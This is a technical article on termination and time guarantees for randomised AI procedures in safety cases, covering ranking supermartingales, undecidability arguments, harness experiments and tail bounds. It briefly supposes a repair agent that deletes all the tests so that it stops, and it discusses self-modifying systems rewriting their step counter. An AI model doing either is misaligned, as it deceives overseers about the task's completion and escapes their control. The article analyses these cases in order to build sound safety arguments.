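# Termination and time guarantees for randomised AI decision procedures in safety cases

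## Randomised procedures and what "it will stop" can mean

A randomised procedure makes some of its choices at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. Many AI systems work this way. A robot's motion planner may try random paths until it finds one free of obstacles. A language model generates its answer by randomly choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A software agent built on such a model proposes a change, runs a check, and tries again if the check fails. The running time T is the number of steps before a run stops, measured in a stated unit such as tokens, model calls or seconds. For these procedures, T is a random quantity that nobody can know beforehand.

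Anyone who deploys such a system where delay or error can do harm has to argue that it will stop in time with an acceptable answer. But "it will stop" can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and it is easy to prove a weak claim and then rely on a stronger one.

### Why decide by chance at all

Karp's *An introduction to randomized algorithms* (1991) gives two main reasons for letting a program make random choices. The randomised version is often faster, or needs less memory, than the best known non-random version, and it is nearly always simpler to write. Motwani and Raghavan's *Randomized Algorithms* (1995) gives another reason, which bears more directly on safety. An adversary who knows a fixed rule can construct an input on which it does badly. If the program picks at random among many rules, the adversary will struggle to find one input that defeats most of them.

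Random draws also break deadlocks. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor and follow the same fixed rule may both step to the same side for ever; if each picks a side at random, every round frees them with probability one half. And for an agent that retries, randomness is what makes retrying worthwhile in the first place. A deterministic program that failed once on an input will fail on it every time. (So will a randomised one, if the software around it restarts every attempt from the same random seed.)

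### Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and the language model that is neither

A Las Vegas procedure is always right when it stops, but its running time is random. Motwani and Raghavan's example is randomised quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one number at random, splitting the rest into those smaller and those larger, and doing the same to each part. The output is always in order, and only the number of comparisons varies. The average for n numbers is at most 2n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is just under 15,000 for a list of 1,000 numbers. The worst possible run on that list compares every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons.

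A Monte Carlo procedure has a bounded running time but may give a wrong answer, with a probability that has a known bound. Karp describes a test, due to Solovay and Strassen, of whether a whole number is composite. The test draws a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it. If the number under test is composite, at least half of the possible draws will show that it is; if it is prime, none will. The test stops after 100 draws, and the chance that it fails to detect a composite number is below 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>. The user sets the running time in advance by choosing the number of draws, and the error bound holds for every composite number.

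The name "Las Vegas" comes from Babai's *Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing* (1979), where it has a slightly different meaning. Babai's procedures run for a bounded time and return either the right answer or, with probability below one half, a question mark. A Las Vegas procedure in the modern sense becomes a procedure of this kind once it has a cutoff, a point at which something outside the procedure stops the run whether or not it has finished. The uncertainty is then about whether the run will produce an answer, rather than how long it will take.

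Babai's criterion for a Las Vegas procedure, the stronger kind, was that somebody can check the result. A checker can also turn a Monte Carlo procedure into a Las Vegas one. Suppose an attempt takes 10 seconds on average and is right with probability 0.2, and a check takes 2 seconds. Repeating the attempt and check until the check passes takes (10 + 2)/0.2 = 60 seconds on average, by a formula that Motwani and Raghavan set as an exercise. The conversion needs a checker that never passes a wrong answer, and no such checker exists for much of what people ask AI systems to do.

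*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a random procedure on a fixed prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the draw is an end-of-text marker or the answer reaches a set length. The length limit guarantees that the procedure stops. If nobody checks the answers, it can stop with a wrong one, so it is not a Las Vegas procedure. It is not a Monte Carlo procedure either, because nobody knows its error probability. Computing that probability exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all the bad answers, and the number of complete responses grows exponentially with their length (*BEAVER*, 2025). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> sequences of 100 tokens.

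Sampling can estimate the probability of a bad answer for one prompt and one setting, if bad answers can be recognised, but the estimate is a poor guide to other prompts or settings. On one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues drew no harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance). Karp explains that taking the most frequent of many answers works when each answer is right with a probability above one half by some fixed margin. But if a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.4, a majority vote over 101 samples will be wrong about 98% of the time.

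### How strong is the claim?

A loop that retries until it succeeds, where each try independently has a 0.2 probability of success, needs 1/0.2 = 5 tries on average. The probability that it is still running after n tries is 0.8<sup>n</sup>, which is about 33% after 5 tries and 1.2% after 20. Because 0.8<sup>n</sup> is never zero, no fixed number of tries is guaranteed to be enough. An endless run of failures is conceivable, but its probability is zero. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) makes the same point about tossing a coin until it lands heads.

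Saying that a randomised procedure "will stop" can mean four different things. A hard bound is a number of steps that no run can exceed, whatever the random draws. A tail bound is an upper limit on the probability that the running time T exceeds a given number of steps. Finite expected running time means that the average of T is finite, and almost-sure termination means only that the procedure stops with probability 1. The retry loop has all of these except a hard bound.

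A program can stop with probability 1 and still take infinitely many steps on average. *Automated Termination Analysis of Polynomial Probabilistic Programs* (Moosbrugger, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) uses a fair random walk as its example. A counter starts at 10 and goes up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step, and the program stops when the counter reaches zero.

A few lines of algebra establish the result. Suppose the counter starts at 1 and has probability h of ever reaching zero. Half the time it gets there on the first step. Otherwise it goes to 2 and must then get from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0, each of which also has probability h. So h = 1/2 + h²/2, and the only solution is h = 1. By the same reasoning, the average number of steps m satisfies m = 1 + (1/2)(2m) = 1 + m. No finite number satisfies this equation, so the average is infinite. A counter that starts at 10 must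 pass through 1 to reach zero, so its average is infinite too.

Half of all runs of this walk from 10 finish within about 220 steps, but about 8% are still going after 10,000 steps, and about 0.8% after a million.

| Claim | In symbols | Retry loop, success 0.2 | Fair walk from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bound | T ≤ N in every run | none | none |
| Tail bound at a deadline N | P(T > N) ≤ δ | 1.2% at 20 tries | about 8% at 10,000 steps |
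| Finite expected running time | E[T] < ∞ | 5 tries | infinite |
| Almost-sure termination | P(T < ∞) = 1 | yes | yes |

A hard bound implies everything else in the table. Finite expected running time implies almost-sure termination, because any positive probability of running for ever would make the average infinite. The converse fails for the fair walk, which terminates almost surely but has infinite expected running time. Expected running time is the sum of the tail probabilities, P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …, which for the retry loop is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. For the fair walk, these probabilities go to zero, which is all almost-sure termination requires, but they shrink only like one over the square root of the number of steps, so their sum is infinite.

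A tail bound that holds at one deadline sits somewhat outside this ordering, because it does not imply that the procedure stops with probability 1. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić, 2016) gives an example of a walk that starts at 10 and stops once it falls below zero. While the value is at most 100, each step adds a random number between −2 and 1, so the value tends to fall. Above 100, each step adds a random number between −1 and 2, so the value tends to rise and not return. The walk passes 100 with probability below 1 in 100,000. The probability of overrunning a generous deadline is therefore very small, but some runs never end, so no later deadline reduces that probability to zero. This hardly matters if a cutoff is enforced, but without one the runs that never end accumulate on the machine as more runs are started.

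A much more useful claim covers every deadline from some point on. *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015) and *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (2016) both define a "concentration bound" of this sort, which requires the probability of still running to fall at least exponentially beyond some number of steps. The retry loop satisfies it. Any procedure that does also has a finite expected running time, because exponentially shrinking probabilities have a finite sum.

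A safety case for a system with a deadline needs either a hard bound showing that the procedure always finishes in time or a tail bound on the probability that it does not. Almost-sure termination alone is almost worthless here because it allows any delay. Even a finite expected running time helps only if someone can show that it is acceptably short.

### Random draws and random inputs

The bound on randomised quicksort's average number of comparisons holds for every list, because the average is over the procedure's own random draws and assumes nothing about the list's order. A version that always splits on the first element is just as quick when averaged over all possible orders of the list, but it always makes all 499,500 comparisons on 1,000 numbers that are already sorted. An average over inputs depends on a guess about which inputs will turn up, so it fails when the inputs change and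 fails worse when an adversary picks them.

The two kinds of average are easy to confuse with AI systems, because a benchmark score can come from either. Suppose two agents each complete 95% of a set of tasks. One succeeds with probability 0.95 on every task. The other always succeeds on 95 tasks in 100 and never on the remaining 5. If each agent gets three tries per task and a checker detects success, the first fails on about 1 task in 8,000, while the second still fails on 5 in 100. If a hostile user chooses the tasks, the second agent fails every time. Nazeri and colleagues make the same distinction, objecting that earlier estimates of harmful output sampled prompts from datasets and so measured the randomness in the choice of prompt but not the model's own.

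A guarantee over the procedure's own draws also requires that the draws really are random and that whoever picks the input does not know them in advance. It covers only one run. If a prompt works with probability 0.001, an attacker allowed 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

Some choices are neither random draws nor part of the input, such as the order in which tools respond or what a user does halfway through a run. Researchers who study probabilistic programs attribute these choices to an imaginary "scheduler" and look for guarantees that hold for every scheduler. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana show that the average running time can be finite for every scheduler even though no single bound holds for all of them. In a simplified version of their example, a user may add to a job any number of times, and each addition either ends the job at once, with probability one half, or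 quadruples the work left. A user who adds n times leaves a job of size 4<sup>n</sup> with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so the average is at least 2<sup>n</sup>. This average is finite for each n but grows without limit as n increases. Anyone who has to state a time therefore needs the stronger guarantee of one bound on the average that holds for every scheduler.

### Safety properties, liveness properties and safety cases

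Computer scientists sort claims about programs into two classes. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair the violation. However a run begins, though, it can still go on to satisfy a liveness property. Safety in this sense need not involve harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is serving requests in the order they arrive.

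Termination is a liveness property, so no log of an unfinished run, however long, can refute the claim that the run will eventually stop. Stopping within 1,000 steps is a safety property, because a run that reaches step 1,001 has observably violated it. A cutoff therefore replaces a claim that no observation can refute with one that a simple counter can enforce. Alpern and Schneider split total correctness into a safety part, that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness part, that it does stop. A Las Vegas procedure satisfies the safety part by definition, so only termination remains to be shown.

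Alpern and Schneider count a program as having a property only if all its possible runs do. By that definition the retry loop does not terminate, because in one possible run every attempt fails. Almost-sure termination relaxes the requirement by allowing runs that never stop, as long as their total probability is zero.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that developers of the most capable AI systems have since adopted it. For the retry loop, part of such a case might be the claim that fewer than 2% of runs need more than 20 tries. The argument would be that every try succeeds with probability at least 0.2, whatever happened on earlier tries, so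 at most 1.2% of runs go past 20. The evidence would be records of past tries, and the context would specify the tasks, the model version and the checker. All four parts are necessary. For example, if a new model version lowers the success rate to 0.1, about 12% of runs will go past 20 tries, and the records from the previous version will no longer support the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for an AI safety case in which a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it.

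### The repair agent

Suppose a software agent is repairing a program that fails 10 tests. At each step the agent edits the code and runs the tests. With probability 0.5 the edit makes one failing test pass, with probability 0.2 it makes one passing test fail, and otherwise it changes no test result. The agent stops when all the tests pass.

This is the walk from 10 again, but biased downward. The number of failing tests falls by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per step on average, and termination proofs rely on this kind of steady average decrease. The quickest possible run takes 10 steps and happens about once in 1,000 runs. There is no hard bound on the number of steps, because any number of edits in a row can leave the number of failing tests unchanged.

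The agent's average running time is finite only because it is more likely to fix a test than to break one. If both probabilities were 0.35, it would still finish with probability 1, but its average running time would be infinite. If it fixed a test with probability 0.2 and broke one with probability 0.5, its chance of ever finishing would be (0.2/0.5)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10,000.

Those last two results assume that the number of failing tests can grow without limit, which can't happen in a real test suite. With 200 tests, even the agent that breaks more tests than it fixes will reach zero failing tests with probability 1, and the average number of steps it takes is finite, at about 2 × 10<sup>80</sup>.

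The model also assumes that all tests are equally hard and that every step has the same probabilities, whatever happened before. Real agents are unlikely to behave this way. An agent that has misread the code may keep making the same useless edit, and the last failing test may well be the hardest. Anyone who relies on 0.5 and 0.2 will have to show that the agent keeps to those rates through the last test.

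## Proving that a random procedure stops

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will stop. Several authors have drawn conclusions about AI safety from this, some of them too strong. Proving that one particular procedure stops is a different task and often quite easy. The usual method is to find a measure of the remaining work that falls on average at every step. The same measure also bounds the average running time.

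### No test works for every program

Turing proved that no checker can take any program and input and always answer correctly whether the run will stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". Either answer about this program would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the checker is always correct.

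Rice's theorem (1953) extends the undecidability of the halting problem to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it ever acts outside its permitted set of actions (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*). The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

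In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses the best human minds. They consider a function that could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. For any program and input, one could write a second program that runs the first in isolation and, if it finishes, does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when the first one stops, so the function would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They conclude that no procedure can let every harmless program run and block every harmful one.

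The proof is correct, but it concerns a single test that would work for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that many individual programs are still predictable. They also mention formal verification, in which engineers prove properties of restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They reject it for superintelligence because they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. This is a judgement that the theorem does not establish. Even a system that can run any program can be placed inside software that stops it after an hour.

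The search for busy beavers shows how far case-by-case proof can go. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts on a blank tape and writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. Researchers had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and they believed, but had not proved, that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, determined which five-state machines stop and published a computer-checked proof that none of these runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. No general method can work for machines of every size, and the collaborators used different arguments for different families of machine.

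*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Even if this is true of behaviour in general, a step counter can still guarantee that the system stops.

### Building the stop into the design

In their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues present the argument that their 2025 article develops. They start from the same theorems but emphasise that these concern arbitrary AI systems. Nobody can write a checker that works for every such system, but engineers can build a system from parts already proved to have the property they want, joined in ways that preserve it. Melo and colleagues argue that stopping should be one of these built-in properties.

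A neural network without loops, for example, always finishes because it performs a fixed number of simple operations. If its input is L bits long and somebody has written a program that checks whether an output is acceptable, a computer can run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and check every output. Whether the network ever gives an unacceptable output is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure always answers the question correctly in finite time. But checking every input is hopeless in practice. For 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a machine that checks a billion inputs a second would need 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. This also requires the network to finish, since otherwise there is no output to check, and they say that the main difficulty is writing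 the checking program.

A length limit guarantees that each answer from a language model ends, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run for ever. Some methods are designed to make stopping less likely. Melo and colleagues cite one that suppresses the token that ends a model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. They propose a counter over the whole execution, or a parameter inside the model that drives it to a final state after a limited number of rounds. They also suggest a utility function with a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward.

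The time charge is much weaker than the counter, because it stops the system only if the system maximises the utility that its designers wrote down, whereas a counter outside the system's control stops it whatever it is trying to do. Melo and colleagues show that it is undecidable in general whether an AI system pursues the objective its designers specified.

The halting problem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, whereas real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits has 2<sup>M</sup> possible states. If it runs without random draws or outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself for ever, so watching it for 2<sup>M</sup> steps settles whether it stops. Melo and colleagues argue that this does not help engineers, because checking one computer takes a much larger one, and a single megabit of memory gives 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states. They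 suggest designing for a limit more like 2<sup>80</sup> steps. That many steps would still take 38 million years at a billion steps a second, or two weeks at a billion billion, so most deadlines will have to be far shorter.

Proving that a finite procedure stops is no more useful when the procedure makes random draws. A procedure with finitely many states and fixed probabilities stops with probability 1 exactly when it can reach a stopping state from every state it might enter, and its average running time is then finite. But that average can still be far too long to be practical, as it is for the repair agent that breaks more tests than it fixes in a suite of 200.

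Stopping does not make a system safe. For example, a repair agent that deletes all the tests will stop promptly. Melo and colleagues state that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee alignment. They add that the same construction can yield a provably misaligned system, because anyone can alter the outputs of a program that is sure to finish.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to them directly in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that exhaustive search can check any one fixed finite system, although the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. But a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite configurations, and he argues that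 a useful guarantee must cover them all. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite configuration. A search would eventually find a configuration that violates the statement if one exists, but no search can always confirm that none exists.

This matters less for a safety case, because its authors redo it when the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita allows for a similar approach, in which the system halts after each modification until a check of the new version has finished, though this causes delay. A guarantee of stopping can even hold after self-modification without a new check, if the system cannot rewrite the counter. The argument is stronger against attempts to certify in advance, once and for all, that a self-modifying system will keep some other property, such as never taking a harmful action.

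### How much harder random draws make it

Random choices make the general question even harder. In *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, Kaminski and Katoen (2015) rank such questions by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" their definitions need. An ordinary program stops on a given input if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. This definition has one layer, and anybody can confirm a "yes" by running the program for long enough. A randomised program stops with probability 1 if, for every margin above zero, there is a number of steps by which the probability of having stopped is within that margin of 1. This definition has two layers, and Kaminski and Katoen proved that no equivalent definition has only one.

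| Question | Layers | Standard name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program stop on this input? | there is | Σ⁰₁ |
| Does an ordinary program stop on every input? | for every, there is | Π⁰₂ |
| Does a randomised program stop with probability 1 on this input? | for every, there is | Π⁰₂ |
| Does it do so on every input? | for every, there is | Π⁰₂ |
| Is its average running time finite on this input? | there is, for every | Σ⁰₂ |
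| Is its average running time finite on every input? | for every, there is, for every | Π⁰₃ |

Deciding whether a randomised program stops with probability 1 on a single input is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program stops on all inputs. Even a hypothetical device that could always tell whether an ordinary program stops on a given input could not solve either problem in general.

Kaminski and Katoen also show that a computer can approximate a program's average outcome from below, as closely as anyone likes, by following more and more of the possible runs. The probability of stopping can be approximated in the same way. If a program stops with probability above 0.99, a computer can therefore eventually confirm this, although it cannot in general confirm that the probability is exactly 1. A computer could in principle calculate the exact probability that a program is still running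 after 1,000 steps, because only finitely many sequences of coin tosses can occur in that time, though there may be as many as 2<sup>1,000</sup> sequences to add up. In theory, then, a claim about a fixed deadline is easier to settle than the much weaker claim that the program stops eventually.

### A measure that falls on average

These theorems do not rule out proving that a particular procedure stops. For an ordinary program, the standard method is to find a whole number that falls at every step and cannot go below zero. For example, a loop that starts with 10 items and removes one each time must end after 10 rounds. The repair agent's number of failing tests does not fall at every step, because an edit can break a test, but it does fall on average, which is enough to prove that the agent stops.

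A ranking supermartingale is a measure V of the remaining work that is never negative and that, until the procedure stops, falls on average by at least a fixed amount ε at every step, whatever has happened so far. In symbols, while the procedure is running,

E[V<sub>t+1</sub> | everything up to step t] ≤ V<sub>t</sub> − ε.

If such a measure exists, the average running time is at most its starting value divided by ε:

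E[T] ≤ V<sub>0</sub>/ε.

The proof is short. The step after step t takes place only if the procedure is still running, which has probability P(T > t), so that step lowers the average of V by at least ε × P(T > t). Once the procedure has stopped, V stays where it is. After n steps, the average of V is therefore at most

V<sub>0</sub> − ε[P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)].

V is never negative, so its average is never negative either, and the sum in brackets cannot exceed V<sub>0</sub>/ε. This bound holds for every n, and the sum approaches the average running time as n grows, so the average running time is also at most V<sub>0</sub>/ε. Because the average running time is finite, the procedure stops with probability 1.

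For the repair agent, let V be the number of failing tests. V starts at 10 and falls by 0.3 per step on average, so the average running time is at most 10/0.3, or 33.3 steps. The bound is exact because the average fall is exactly 0.3 at every step and V is zero when the agent stops.

Every part of the definition is necessary. If V could be negative, a counter that runs 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and so on would meet the definition in a loop that never ends. If the falls could shrink, V could go from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on without reaching zero. The fall must also hold after every history. Suppose the agent interprets half of its tasks correctly, and the number of failing tests on those falls by an average of 0.6 per step. It misinterprets the other half and makes no progress on them. The average fall across all tasks at the first step is still 0.3, but half of the runs never end.

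The number of failing tests does not always work as V. Suppose the last failing test is much harder than the others, so that when only one test still fails, the agent fixes it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5 and breaks another with probability 0.2 as before. The number of failing tests then rises by 0.1 per step on average, so the proof can no longer use it as V. Counting the last test as 5 units of work solves this. With one test failing, V is 5. It falls by 5 with probability 0.1 and rises by 1 with probability 0.2, so it again falls by 0.3 on average. V now starts at 9 + 5 = 14, so the average running time is 14/0.3, or about 47 steps.

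Software can find suitable measures for some kinds of program. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* gives a way to search for a V that is a polynomial in the program's variables. But such methods take the probabilities from the program's code, which does not include a language model's chance of fixing a test.

### Changing the agent's odds

Small changes in the odds can have large effects. In each row below, the agent starts with 10 failing tests, and the number of failing tests can grow without limit. The remaining probability in each row is the chance that an edit changes nothing.

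| Fixes a test | Breaks a test | Average fall per step | Probability of ever finishing | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 33.3 steps |
| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 1 | 500 steps |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | about 11% | infinite |

With equal odds there is no positive ε, so the ranking rule does not apply. If it did, it would prove that the average running time is finite, when it is infinite.

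The 11% in the last row comes from the same kind of equation as for the fair walk. The probability h that the agent ever reduces the number of failing tests by one satisfies h = 0.4 + 0.1h + 0.5h², whose solutions are 0.8 and 1. Because the agent breaks tests more often than it fixes them, it has a positive probability of never making this reduction, so h = 0.8. To finish, the agent must make 10 such reductions, which has probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

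The agent never finishes in 89% of its runs, but the completed runs don't show this. Among those runs, the agent fixes a test with probability 0.5 at each step and breaks one with probability 0.4, and the average run takes 100 steps. Someone who recorded only completed runs would measure an average fall of 0.1 failing tests per step and wrongly conclude from the ranking rule that the agent always finishes.

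### When progress is not steady

A lexicographic ranking extends the ranking rule to procedures that lack a single, steadily falling measure, such as those with loops inside loops or with one stage that creates work for the next. It uses a list of measures in order of importance. At every step, some measure on the list must fall on average by a fixed amount and those above it must not rise on average, but those below it can change in any way.

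Suppose an agent begins with one subtask and plans before it works. Each round of planning has an even chance of being the last; otherwise it quadruples the number of subtasks. The agent then completes the subtasks one at a time. A lexicographic ranking with two measures proves that the agent finishes with probability 1. The first measure is 1 during planning and 0 afterwards, so it falls by one half on average in each round of planning. The second is the number of subtasks, which may rise during planning but falls by 1 at each step once the work starts. The average running time is still infinite, because each further quadrupling is half as likely but leaves four times the work. A lexicographic ranking is therefore not enough to guarantee a deadline.

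A rule due to McIver, Morgan, Kaminski and Katoen covers cases where V does not fall on average, such as the agent with equal odds. The rule requires that V never rise on average and that each step have probability at least p(V) of lowering V by at least d(V), where p and d are always positive and do not increase as V grows. For that agent, V is the number of failing tests, p is 0.35 and d is 1.

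The rule works because a non-negative quantity that never rises on average seldom becomes very large. If 10 tests are failing at the start, the probability that the number ever reaches 1,000 is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. While the number stays below 1,000, the agent has some chance of fixing all the remaining tests, so the probability that it runs for ever in that range is zero. It therefore finishes with probability at least 99%. Repeating the argument with larger limits, such as 10,000 and 100,000, brings this lower bound arbitrarily close to 100%. The rule gives no bound on the average running time.

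Other procedures have a small probability of running for ever. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the example of a walk that tends not to return once it passes 100. They handle such procedures with a stochastic invariant, a condition that holds throughout a run except with probability at most p. If a ranking supermartingale works for as long as the condition holds, the procedure stops with probability at least 1 − p.

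Suppose the repair agent keeps to its usual rates of 0.5 and 0.2 while fewer than 20 tests fail, but becomes confused if 20 ever fail at once and may then never recover. The condition is that fewer than 20 tests fail. To find p, let k be the number of failing tests and consider 2.5<sup>k</sup>. Each step multiplies this quantity on average by 0.5/2.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.3 = 1, so its average stays the same. It starts at 2.5<sup>10</sup> and reaches 2.5<sup>20</sup> with probability at most 1/2.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 9,500, for the same reason that the fair walk seldom reaches 1,000. The agent therefore stops with probability at least 99.98%.

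Nobody knows the probabilities of the environment's choices, so V must fall by at least ε on average for every choice the environment might make. Suppose a colleague decides which failing test the agent works on next. The agent's chance of a fix ranges from 0.5 on the easiest test to 0.3 on the hardest, while its chance of breaking something stays at 0.2. V then falls by at least 0.1 per step on average, and the average running time is at most 100 steps whatever the colleague chooses. In Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's example, no single bound holds for every scheduler.

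If the colleague could also add failing tests without limit, the agent might never finish. If the colleague can add at most five, V can include the tests the colleague could still add. V then starts at 15, adding a test leaves it unchanged, and the bound on the average number of steps becomes 150.

### A drift for the actual model

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply the ranking rule to AI agents. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that carries out, changes or refuses what the model proposes. Their proposition covers the model, harness and environment together, and assumes that this combined system stays within a set of safe states. Suppose a non-negative measure W is zero once the task is complete, and until then falls on average by at least δ at each step, whatever has happened so far. The expected time to completion is then at most the starting value of W divided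 by δ. Zhong and Zhu require the average change in W, called its drift, to be "measured or justified" for the actual pair of model and harness, so a figure for last year's model, or for the same model with different tools, is not enough.

The drift is hard to measure because the rule requires a minimum after every history, while a log gives averages. The average fall over all recorded steps could be 0.3 even if the procedure made no progress on the last test. Engineers can estimate the fall separately for each situation that might matter, such as each number of tests remaining, and use the smallest value. However, each estimate needs its own data, and engineers will not have data for situations they did not consider.

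Zhong and Zhu are similarly strict about the assumptions behind their safety proofs, such as the range of proposals the model can make. They require outside justification for the bound on the probability of breaking an assumption, and do not accept a frequency from one finite experiment. If that probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per step, the probability that the system leaves its safe states within 100 steps is at most 1%. By 10,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

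Leaving history out of the description can also cause a proof to fail when it would otherwise succeed. Suppose an agent alternates between reading code, which fixes nothing, and editing it, which reduces the number of failing tests by 0.6 on average. The number of failing tests does not fall during a reading step, so it cannot serve as V on its own. If the description records which step comes next, V can be the number of failing tests, plus 0.3 when the next step is to read. V then falls by 0.3 on average at every step.

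Zhong and Zhu prove a related result about safety. In one of their examples, a tool is in state 0 or state 1, and the model makes one of two proposals depending on its history. Each proposal is safe in only one of the states. If the history always matches the state, nothing goes wrong. But a description that omits the history must allow both proposals in both states, so neither state can be proved safe.

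They also distinguish staying safe from making progress, and tested the difference with a language model that proposed updates to records. The harness had to send each update to whichever of several back-end systems was currently authoritative. They ran 450 episodes under each of four arrangements, and in 428 of the 450 the model's proposals stayed within the range assumed in the proofs.

| Arrangement | Violations | Tasks completed | Completions the harness could verify |
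|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 0 of 428 | 428 | 428 |
| No information about the back-end systems | 0 of 428 | 0 | 0 |
| Some routes unavailable to the harness | 0 of 428 | 410 | 410 |
| No check that an update took effect | 0 of 428 | 410 | none |

The full harness also kept to a hard bound, taking at most 2L steps for a task of L updates, as the theory predicts. The guarantee does not cover the other 22 episodes, about 5% of the total, in which the model made proposals outside the assumed range. Because Zhong and Zhu designed the tasks to bring out each kind of failure, the completion rates do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

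Without information about the back-end systems, the harness could not tell which one was authoritative. Holding the update was the only action that was safe in every case, so the harness held every time. It had as few violations as the full harness but never completed a task. Holding leaves W unchanged, so the drift is zero and gives no bound on the time to completion.

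## From an average running time to a deadline

The repair agent takes 33.3 steps on average. Someone who needs its answer within 200 steps must also know how often it takes longer, and the average alone is weak evidence of that. A limit on how much the remaining work can change in one step gives a far stronger guarantee. Even a procedure with an infinite average running time can meet a deadline if the surrounding software restarts slow runs. But restarts don't help when every attempt fails for the same reason, which can easily happen when one model makes all the attempts.

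### What the average alone guarantees

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m reaches n or more with probability at most m/n. The repair agent's runs average 33.3 steps, so at most 17% of them last 200 steps or more. If more did, those runs alone would contribute over 34 steps to the average. For the inequality to guarantee that at most one run in a million reaches the deadline, the deadline would have to be over 33 million steps.

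The ranking rule does not improve on this by itself. Suppose another agent starts with 10 units of work. Its first edit finishes the job with probability 0.838 and otherwise raises the remaining work to 60 units, which the agent then reduces by exactly 0.3 per step. The average work left after the first edit is 0.162 × 60, or about 9.7 units, so that edit also reduces the work by about 0.3 on average. This agent satisfies the ranking rule with the same numbers as the repair agent and has the same average running time, but 16% of its runs take 201 steps.

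### Using the size of each step

The repair agent cannot behave like this, because each edit changes the number of failing tests by at most one. If it kept editing with the same odds after finishing, it would reduce the number of failing tests by 60 on average over 200 steps. A run that has not finished after 200 steps has reduced the number by less than 10, which is more than 50 short of the average. A shortfall that large would require many unlucky edits, which is improbable.

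Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits the probability of a shortfall of a given size. For changes between −1 and +1 and an average fall of 0.3 per step, it gives, for any n above 33,

P(T > n) ≤ exp(−(0.3n − 10)²/(2n)).

At 200 steps this is exp(−6.25), or 0.2%. It drops below one in a million at 371 steps. The agent's odds are also simple enough to calculate the exact probabilities:

| Deadline | Markov | Hoeffding | Exact probability of running longer |
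|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 33% | 14% | about 0.3% |
| 200 steps | 17% | 0.2% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 371 steps | 9% | 1 in a million | about 4 in a trillion |

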